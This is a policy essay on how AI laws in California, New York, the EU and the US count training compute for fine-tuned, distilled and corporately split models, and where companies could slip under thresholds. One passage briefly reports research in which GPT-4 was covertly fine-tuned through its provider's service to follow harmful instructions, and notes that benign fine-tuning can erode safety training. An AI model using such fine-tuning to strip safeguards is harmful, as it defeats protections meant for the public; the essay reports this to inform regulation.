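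Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to amendments in August 2024, partly to reassure the open-source community. The amendments added the $10 million condition. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee includes the test of 3 × 10^25 operations but not that condition. The amendments also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have set the compute thresholds from 2027. The text on LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* page instead creates a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency and has the agency update the definition of a covered model every year. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a board of nine members, with seats for the open-source community and for industry.

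At 2024 prices, the $10 million condition would not have exempted anyone who fine-tuned a model, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost more than $30 million. It would have mattered only if the price of compute had fallen by almost three quarters or the state had lowered the compute threshold. The condition was therefore a small concession, though it would have helped protect developers from a stricter regulator.

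It also left a gap. The $10 million condition appeared in the definition of a derivative too, so under a literal reading, a version that cost $1 million to fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Yet cheap fine-tuning is how people remove a model's safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, and the veto meant no court had to resolve it.

The fine-tuning test was a weak anti-evasion measure because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, it applied only when the base model was already covered. If a developer started from a model trained with 10^25 operations, it appears that no amount of fine-tuning would have counted. The test mainly decided which company was responsible for models that the bill would have covered anyway.

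### The EU's one-third rule

A recital in the EU's AI Act says that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

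The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. The standard formula for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning that updates the whole model leaves N unchanged, so one third of the compute means one third as much data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier becomes a provider after about 5 trillion more, whatever the model's size. SB 1047's fixed figure, by contrast, would have been 30% of a base model's training compute at 10^26 operations but only 3% at 10^27.

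In the guidelines, the Commission gives no experiment or calculation to support the one-third threshold, only its expectation that a modification of this size will produce a significant change. By the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more compute reduces test loss by about 4%, twice the reduction they thought necessary. The Commission's threshold is therefore more lenient than theirs, although neither has much evidence from actual fine-tuning behind it.

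A modifier who crosses the threshold needs technical documentation only for the modification, and a copyright policy and data summary only for the new data. But if the base model is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

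#### When the base model's compute is unknown

The one-third rule requires the base model's training compute, which many companies keep secret. If a modifier doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses one third of the relevant legal threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk base model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose one.

If the base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this becomes a provider after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on the modification, while one who doesn't know becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, a quarter of that amount. Every model that is in the top tier because of its compute used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the substitute threshold is always stricter for those models, and the gap widens as base models grow.

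The difference is larger just below the top tier. For a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the trigger is 2.7 × 10^24 if the modifier knows the figure and 3.3 × 10^22, 80 times lower, if not. At the price used above, the lower amount of compute costs about $40,000. A small firm could become a provider because the base model's developer kept its training compute secret.

The substitute applies only if the modifier cannot estimate the original model's training compute. For many open models, the modifier can look up the number of parameters and, if the developer has published the number of training tokens, use the standard formula to make an estimate. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, but outsiders usually fine-tune these models through the provider's own service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may then determine who made the modification, which would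 often mean the original provider. The substitute therefore matters most for open models whose developers disclose little about their training.

The Commission calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and says that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, but more may do so as modifiers use more compute. Any such growth in coverage will depend on the rule as well as on compute, since someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only because the Commission treats the result as a new model.

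### Inheriting the base model's compute

The guidelines don't cover modifications that take an ordinary model over 10^25 FLOP; their section on modifiers deals only with base models already in the top tier. But the Commission's counting rule for reused weights makes no exception for weights that someone else trained. The following cases are an interpretation of the section and the rule together.

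A company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. A second company, with no connection to the first, trains it further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 37.5% of the original compute, so the second company becomes the provider of a new model. The new model's cumulative compute includes the training behind the weights it started from:

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Act therefore presumes that the modified model is a systemic-risk model, though neither company used 10^25 FLOP. The modifier takes on the top-tier duties after spending about $3.75 million on compute. The first company's duties don't change.

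A recital limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but that passage concerns documentation and similar duties, and it would be strange to assess the risks of the last 3 × 10^24 FLOP separately from the rest of the model. Counting the inherited compute also seems to fit the Act's purpose, because the finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a single company that had done all the work would have had the same duties. The clause extends top-tier duties to more companies, but the model is the kind the threshold was meant to cover.

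If the modifier instead adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still above the threshold. But the modification uses 31% of the original model's compute, so under the indicative test the modifier is not a provider, and nobody has top-tier duties for the result. This gap exists only for base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, any modification large enough to take the total over 10^25 also uses more than one third of the base model's compute.

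The gap is wider when different companies modify a model in succession. Suppose one company adds 20% to the same base model and releases the result at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An unrelated company then adds another 20%. The guidelines don't specify whether its "original model" is the first company's base or the version it downloaded, so its 20% is either 1.6 × 10^24 or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.12 × 10^25 or 1.15 × 10^25. Neither company's addition is close to one third, although together they add at least 40% to the base model. A single company that did both rounds would have been the provider of a systemic-risk model.

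A company can't easily exploit this by hiring a contractor for one of the rounds, because the Commission attributes work to the company on whose behalf it is done. But several unrelated developers often modify an open model in turn, and the one-third rule counts each developer's training separately. Adding their contributions together would close this gap, but it would also make the last developer responsible for everyone else's training, even if that developer had added only 1%.

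### Two readings of California's current law

California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill, has no minimum. In the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model's compute includes the original training run, any later training and any other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same wording.

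The July 2026 text of the US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, differs only in using "substantial modification" instead of "material modifications". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That definition fits awkwardly in a clause about counting compute, since releasing weights requires no further training. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill has since been revised, so the wording may not last.

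All three texts leave it unclear whose original training run counts. On a narrow reading, a developer adds up only the compute from its own training stages, as in the two-stage example at the start. On a wide reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model must also count all the compute used to train it. A company that fine-tunes an open model trained with 10^26 operations would then be a frontier developer, even if its own work took an hour on a single computer.

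Published opinion is divided on whether SB 53 covers those who fine-tune someone else's model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a blog post from the bill's final weeks in the legislature, reads the bill narrowly and concludes that they have no obligations. It predicts that large companies will routinely license a base model and customise it, and that California will then legislate to cover them too. A reader commented that the bill contains no such exemption and asked why the original training run would not count for someone who fine-tunes.

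In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, writes that the statute seems to count the base model's compute. He gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, depending on how much compute Alibaba used to train the model. Alibaba had not disclosed that figure, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could apply the test with confidence.

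Law firms have mostly left open whether compute carries over from one company to another. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both describe the compute as cumulative without addressing this question. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. That is sensible under either reading, but it means the wording creates legal work even for companies that turn out to have no duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep", but attributes it to rising compute, not to the clause on fine-tuning.

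#### Weighing the text

The text of SB 53 better supports the narrow reading, because it defines a frontier developer separately from a frontier model. The developer must have trained, or begun training, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22 has used only 10^22. That person would not be a frontier developer, even if the modified model counts as a frontier model.

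The argument is not conclusive. The specification includes "the original training run", as the reader noted in the comment on *More on SB 53*. The words about use could also be meant to cover a developer that has started a large run but not finished it. The federal bill is more open to the wide reading, because its July text requires only that an entity has trained a frontier model using enough computing power, and doesn't mention the entity's own use of that power.

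SB 53's review clause further supports the narrow reading. It directs the California Department of Technology, in its review of the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, to recommend definitions that cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Airbnb's customer service team is plainly not at that frontier. The department must also aim for definitions that people can apply before they begin training and that outsiders can verify. The wide reading meets neither requirement when the base model's compute is secret.

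The narrow reading still leaves the evasion route open. If one company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, the resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company counts as a frontier developer. Curl worries about a related case, in which application companies such as Cursor and Harvey fine-tune open models and sell products close to the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Microsoft but not Airbnb.

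Curl expects the Department of Technology to make this change, but under the statute it can only recommend one to the legislature. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. The department stopped taking comments in June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page shows no report filed yet. New York may settle the question sooner because the RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Cooley.

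The choice between the two readings matters more than any of the percentages above. The table shows how much fine-tuning of a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would make the modifier responsible for the result. Costs are calculated at $125 million per 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Fine-tuning compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, wide reading | Any amount | Almost nothing |
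| EU, base compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 | $38 million |
| EU, base compute known | More than 6.7 × 10^25 | $83 million |
| SB 53, narrow reading | More than 10^26 | $125 million |

Under the wide reading, SB 53's revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. But that test counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. Out of Control cites a 2024 count of around 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million, and any of them that fine-tuned a sufficiently large open model would become a large frontier developer.

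### Whether to regulate modifiers at all

The case for regulating modifiers begins with the risks they can add to a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that modifiers can increase risk by making a model more capable or by weakening the safeguards that the original developer built in.

Making a finished model more capable can be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite research by Tom Davidson and others that measured how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as various techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a technique involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

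Removing safeguards is also cheap, and it can happen by accident. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own service until it acted on harmful instructions. Another study found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training. If modifiers have no duties, they can undo the safeguards that the law requires of the original developer.

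On the other side, there are many modifiers, and they have little in common. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Modifiers include students, hospitals' suppliers and multinational companies, and a rule that suits one may be absurd for another. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small firms, which do much of the work of adapting models to particular fields. Many modifiers know too little about how the base model was made to assess the risks properly. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm, though they think this may be because such a link is hard to prove.

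The paper compares three policies. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. They could make the original developers responsible for limiting what modifiers can do. Or they could pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

Williams and colleagues favour starting with guidance and with duties on original developers, then regulating some modifiers directly if they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Original developers are fewer and richer, so this keeps the number of regulated companies small. But it works much better for closed models than open ones, as the dispute over SB 1047 showed. A developer that has released its weights has little control over later changes, while a modifier who holds the weights may be better placed to find and fix problems than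 one who works through a provider's service. The case for placing some duties on the modifier is therefore stronger for open models.

A compute threshold is a poor way to decide which modifiers the rules should cover. The modifications that most worry Williams and colleagues often use less than 1% of the base model's compute, so the EU's one-third rule and the 15% proposal would both miss them. A threshold low enough to include them would also include tens of thousands of people adapting models for harmless purposes. A high threshold is useful against the evasion that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a developer retrains someone else's model on a large scale to avoid training its own from scratch. To cover modifications that remove safeguards, lawmakers would need a test based on what the modification does, such as whether the model still refuses to help with a weapon.

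## Distillation and training on another model's outputs

A fine-tuned model starts from another model's weights, so a rule can count the compute used to produce those weights. In distillation, a new model (the student) is trained on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher) and need not contain any of its weights. The student's training may use only a small fraction of the compute that went into the teacher, and a threshold that counts only the student's training misses the teacher's compute.

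### Soft labels and generated text

A language model predicts text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the only guide is the token that did come next. A developer can instead train the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. The student then learns the answer and also learns that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Tuesday. Training reduces the mismatch between the two models, which developers commonly measure as

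L = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)].

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models agree exactly, L is zero.

Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities, so developers usually take them from their own models or from open ones. Training on the teacher's written answers requires only a chatbot account. The developer sends the teacher questions and trains the student on the answers as if people had written them. A written answer carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but the method works even when the teacher's owner keeps everything else secret.

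In both cases, the student benefits from training already done on another model. Pistillo and Villalobos chart data from a 2023 study in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less training compute. At that rate, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Their other examples show bigger gaps between the student's compute and the teacher's, but are harder to interpret because they don't establish that the student is equally good. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, Llama 2 7B. All the distilled models they cite date from 2024 or earlier, so the savings may differ for students of the latest reasoning models.

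Distillation can also make published costs misleading. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from DeepSeek's more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. For reasons like these, *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists distillation among the techniques that may quickly make training compute a poor proxy for risk.

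### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) tried to address this directly. The version that passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, provided the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At the price assumed earlier, $125 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million pays for 4 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for distilled models was about one twenty-fifth of the ordinary 10^26.

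The bill defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or "the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A chatbot's answers are its output, so the definition covered ordinary training on generated text as well as training on soft labels. It applied regardless of who owned the larger model or whether the owner had agreed.

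The rest of the definition narrowed the clause considerably. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. If a developer used a frontier model only to grade the student's attempts, and trained the student by reward, that would arguably have been reinforcement learning, which the definition didn't cover. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, so a company could have trained a model of the same size on a rival's answers without triggering the clause. The bill didn't specify how to measure size, and developers of closed models rarely publish it. The student's capabilities also had to be "similar" to the teacher's, but the bill didn't say how similar, so it was unclear whether a student that matched its teacher only in programming would have counted.

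The $5 million floor excluded far more than any of these words. Consider a company that takes an open model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of chatbot output. That takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP,

which costs about $5,000. To spend $5 million on a model of that size, the company would have to train it on more than nine trillion tokens, the scale of a full pre-training run. The clause therefore covered training on a chatbot's outputs in principle but exempted nearly all of it in practice.

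Whether a student model reached the floor also depended on when the teacher model ran, because the bill counted only the compute for a model's "final training run". If the teacher supplied soft labels while the student was training, its computation was arguably part of that run. If the developer generated and stored the teacher's text beforehand, the bill probably excluded both the computation and any fees paid to another company for the text.

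#### Students of students

The clause did not cover a second-generation student, because the teacher had to be a frontier model under the first definition, which was based on 10^26 operations. A student covered by the second definition was itself a frontier model, but a model distilled from that student was not, unless the developer also used outputs from the original teacher. This limit kept the law from covering every later generation of students, but it also left an obvious way around the clause.

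Cheaper computing would have opened another gap. A comment on Zvi's June 2025 blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* pointed out that a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall outside the first definition if it cost $99 million. A fall of just over 20% from the price used above would have been enough to exclude such a model. All models distilled from it would then have been excluded too, because their teacher would no longer have been a frontier model.

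#### Whom the floor protected

The bill that the New York State Senate first printed in March 2025 had no floor in its definition of a distilled model. Another comment on the blog post showed why adding one later mattered. The commenter feared that, without the floor, the bill would have covered a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models if an intern there then spent a few hundred dollars distilling a very large Llama model.

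The March text suggests otherwise, because it already required a large developer to have at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. The intern's model would have failed this test, and the fund's specialised models would not have counted unless they were frontier models themselves. The final bill moved the $5 million test from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model. This mainly helped companies that the law would have covered anyway, since they no longer needed a safety protocol for every cheap student model they released.

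The clause would probably have brought in very few new companies, and would mostly have added models to the lists of companies that already had duties. Those duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a company that only distilled would have needed about 20 student models at $5 million each. Zvi reports an estimate, produced with OpenAI's o3-pro model, that probably no distillation had cost $5 million by June 2025. The same source forecast that by 2029 about six companies, besides the developers of the largest models, would be distilling at that cost. Both figures are guesses, but they are consistent with the clause covering few new companies.

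### How New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it in the new year through a follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Early legal commentary assumed that the distillation clause would survive. On 2 January, before the amendment's text existed, Loring (2026) wrote in *New York's RAISE Act* that distilling from a frontier model could bring companies with over $500 million in revenue under the law. As late as 20 January, Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, combined the new revenue test with the old clause and its $5 million floor.

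A 2026 amendment removed the clause. S8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January, repeals the whole article containing the clause and substitutes one that doesn't mention distillation. In later commentary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* gives the new definition of a frontier model without the clause, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment as the final version. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

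The old clause may have been in force for about a week. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. The amendment postponed the act to 1 January 2027 and set the repeal for the same day, so the clause will have no further effect.

In a memorandum that DWT quotes, Hochul complained that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That passage doesn't single out distillation. The distillation clause probably disappeared because New York adopted California's definitions, which never included one.

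The repeal matters most for a strategy that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a company trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only a smaller student. Under the amended act, the company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. If it is large, it must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But the student is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. If it doesn't, the company can release the student without the transparency report required for frontier models.

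The state's new AI office can't easily restore the clause by regulation, because the statute itself defines a frontier model. From January 2028, the office can use its annual reports to the legislature to recommend changes.

### What the EU counts

According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models. The final guidelines exclude it without giving a reason.

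The guidelines do not exclude the compute used to run the teacher, which counts as synthetic data generation when the teacher writes private text for the student. They don't mention soft labels, but their general rule on compute that adds to a model's capabilities seems to cover the compute used to produce such labels.

This can be the largest part of the total. With two operations per parameter for each token generated or labelled, and six for each token trained on, the ratio of the teacher's work to the student's is

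(2 × teacher's parameters) / (6 × student's parameters).

If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, labelling the data takes more compute than training on it. For example, a student with 30 billion parameters might learn from 11 trillion tokens produced by a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training the student takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher takes 8.8 × 10^24. Together, these two steps take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's upper threshold, although training the student accounts for only about a fifth of that total.

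Erben and colleagues would instead exclude reusable generated text but count distillation when the teacher provides soft labels, because they regard the labels as tailored to the student. Their table doesn't specify which computation this includes, but their test for such inputs would cover running the teacher, not all of its earlier training.

The distinction is hard to defend when the teacher labels a fixed collection of text. The teacher's probabilities don't depend on what the student has learned, and the developer can store them and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. By the study's own test, such labels look much like synthetic data. The distinction makes more sense when the teacher corrects text that the student has just written, because those corrections depend on the student's current state.

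Casper and colleagues go further and count all the compute the developer used for the project, including to train the teacher. They call leaving out the teacher the "distillation loophole" and criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for accounting guidance that permits it. But they exempt existing open models, because anyone can use them for free and records of how they were made are often poor. To stop a company from releasing its own teacher just to exclude it from the count, they suggest that regulators still include anything the company released within about six months before the project began.

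The table applies each approach to the example. The last row uses Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed correction, which multiplies the student's own compute by ten.

| Approach | With soft labels | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 1.08 × 10^25 (probably) | 1.08 × 10^25 if private, 2 × 10^24 if public |
| Erben and colleagues | 1.08 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 if reusable |
| Casper and colleagues, company's own teacher | 4.7 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
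| Casper and colleagues, existing open teacher | 1.08 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold correction | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

Counting the teacher's training closes the gap, but it also covers trivial student models. Training a one-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $750 of compute. If its developer also trained the teacher in the example, the full count would exceed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the student in the EU's top tier. Such a rule needs a floor like New York's.

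It also needs reliable records of where the training data came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to avoid a threshold.

### A tenfold correction

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first is to cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, however small the student. This would include even the $750 model, because there is no minimum cost. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for any model whose developer used distillation or a similar technique, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. This has the same effect as multiplying the student's compute by ten, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25 and fall in the EU's top tier.

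The evidence doesn't support such a large factor for every student. The 60% saving in their chart corresponds to a factor of 2.5, which would make the same student count as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The student would reach the threshold only if the factor were at least five. If the true factor is 2.5, the tenfold rule wrongly covers every student between 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Part of the case for a factor of ten comes from related methods for training game-playing and other agents by reward. In one experiment, agents with teachers matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another, reusing an earlier agent reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match that agent, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. The lower range is more relevant to one evasion route that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a developer uses a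 teacher below the threshold to train a better student. They present ten as an upper limit ("up to"), but lowering the threshold tenfold applies that maximum to everyone.

It is also unclear how much distillation would trigger the lower threshold. Developers now often include some text from other models in their training data. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and used a teacher's answers for only the last 1% of training, the rule, read literally, would still cut its threshold by a factor of ten. The company would have the same duties as one that trained with 10^25 FLOP, even though distillation had saved it very little compute. As more training data comes from models, the lower threshold would gradually become the usual one.

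Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could manage the extra work, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They also noted that a team of six had built Orca and that the number of developers could grow significantly. At the price used above, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million. Many more companies can afford that than the $12.5 million needed for 10^25.

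### The American response to foreign distillation

In 2026 the US government began to treat distillation as a form of theft by foreign competitors. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado's July 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes two measures. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still a bill in July.

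The bill provides for sanctions, export controls and a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers". It doesn't use a compute threshold. Its definition of extraction relies heavily on whether someone broke an AI company's terms of service, and the bill protects only closed models.

Supporters argue that distillation lets foreign companies benefit from expensive American research without paying for it, and that the resulting abilities could help hostile armed forces and intelligence services. A student model may also acquire a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards. This concern overlaps with the purpose of New York's clause, which would have required some student models to have their own safeguards. Maldonado accepts all three concerns and doubts that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets can stop large, state-backed campaigns.

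Maldonado nevertheless objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid many harmless things. If breaking them is enough to count as extraction, a company can widen the reach of a federal law by changing its terms. The $5,000 training run described earlier is far below any compute threshold, yet it could count as extraction if the chatbot's terms prohibit using its answers to train a competing model.

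Maldonado would limit the definition to people who deliberately commit account fraud as part of a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, and for a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Otherwise, the government might list organisations largely on the word of the AI companies that accuse them.

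Even a well-drafted version of the bill would not replace a distillation clause in a compute law, because the bill concerns people who take outputs from someone else's model without permission. It would not cover a company that distils its own unreleased teacher model or one that learns from an open model.

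## Treating linked companies and split projects as one developer

A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting up its company or its computing. A corporate group might put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that has no revenue, which would avoid duties that depend on revenue. It might have two subsidiaries each do half of a training run, or rent chips through a dozen cloud accounts, so that no single company or account reaches the threshold. Lawmakers have responded with rules that treat linked companies as one, and with proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers.

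### Adding up a corporate group

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a group cannot hide its size by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. Adding holding companies between the parent and the laboratory makes no difference, because the definition of an affiliate covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

The definition also covers sister companies. If an investment firm controls both a laboratory and a supermarket chain, the chain's sales count toward the laboratory's $500 million revenue threshold, even if the two have never done business together. SB 53's definitions don't explain what control means. Owning most of the shares is presumably enough, but 50–50 joint ventures and minority investors who can veto the budget are harder cases.

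However, SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. On the narrow reading, two subsidiaries could each do one stage of a model's training and stay below 10^26 operations, just as two unrelated companies could. Neither would be a frontier developer, so the group's revenue would be irrelevant. A court might decide that the parent had trained the model through its subsidiaries, but the definitions don't require it to.

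New York's amended RAISE Act and the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act also mention affiliates only in their size tests. California's vetoed SB 1047 was broader because it defined "person" to include a group of people or companies acting in concert. That definition could have covered the two subsidiaries, as well as unrelated companies that had agreed to split a training run.

### New York's change from compute spending to revenue

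The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 measured a developer's size by its total compute spending on frontier models, which had to exceed $100 million. Because a single ordinary frontier model already had to cost that much, adding up spending across models mattered only for companies that distilled many cheaper models.

The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers, which is right for young companies that spend investors' money on training and sell little. But the amendment also removed the $100 million minimum from the definition of a frontier model, so falling prices can no longer take a model out of the law. A high-revenue company's subsidiary that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million is now a large developer.

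Revenue is easier to check than compute spending, because companies report it in their accounts but rarely publish what a training run cost. But revenue is less closely connected to the risk, since a company can earn it from any kind of business.

### A small laboratory with a new owner

A hypothetical laboratory has 20 employees and $30 million in annual revenue. It trains one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at the price used earlier. In 2027, a retailer with $60 billion in annual sales buys the laboratory to improve its customer service.

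Before the sale, the laboratory counts as a frontier developer in California and New York, but not a large one. Under New York's rules, as DWT describes them, the laboratory must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

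After the sale, the laboratory is a large frontier developer in both states. In New York it must

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its model reports
- send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally
- file a statement identifying its owners, and pay a share of the state AI office's running costs.

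A large developer must file the ownership statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Because the laboratory's model is already running when the sale closes, the act, read literally, requires the laboratory to file before then or suspend its service in the state.

The sale doesn't change the model or the people who run it, but it gives the laboratory an owner that can afford a safety team, and matching duties to resources is a reasonable aim. Without the affiliate rule, the retailer could keep the laboratory as a separate small company and avoid the heavier duties indefinitely. But the rule applies equally to a retailer that had no such plan. In this case, it adds duties to a developer that the law already covered. The retailer has trained no models, and DWT notes that companies that only use or build on other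 companies' models are not frontier developers.

It is unclear when the laboratory becomes large. Both states use revenue from the previous calendar year. The retailer had $60 billion in revenue in 2026, so on a literal reading the laboratory becomes large on the day of the sale. If only companies that were already affiliates in 2026 count, the laboratory becomes large in January 2028.

#### The federal test

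Under the July text of the US House of Representatives bill, a developer would have at least 90 days after it first qualified as large to publish its framework and hire an auditor. It would have to check its status on the first day of every month, using revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

The spending test makes the sale less likely to matter, but it also produces some odd results. It counts affiliates' spending on any AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whether or not a frontier model is involved. Suppose the laboratory has spent $200 million over three years, and the retailer has spent $300 million a year on software that forecasts demand and recommends products. Together they have spent

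200 + 3 × 300 = $1,100 million,

which is above the bill's $1 billion threshold. If the retailer had spent $200 million a year, the total would be $800 million and the laboratory would not be large. Its duties would therefore depend on the cost of the retailer's forecasting software. Representative Scott Franklin, who introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, described it as focusing on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A retailer's customer-service laboratory is probably not one that Franklin had in mind.

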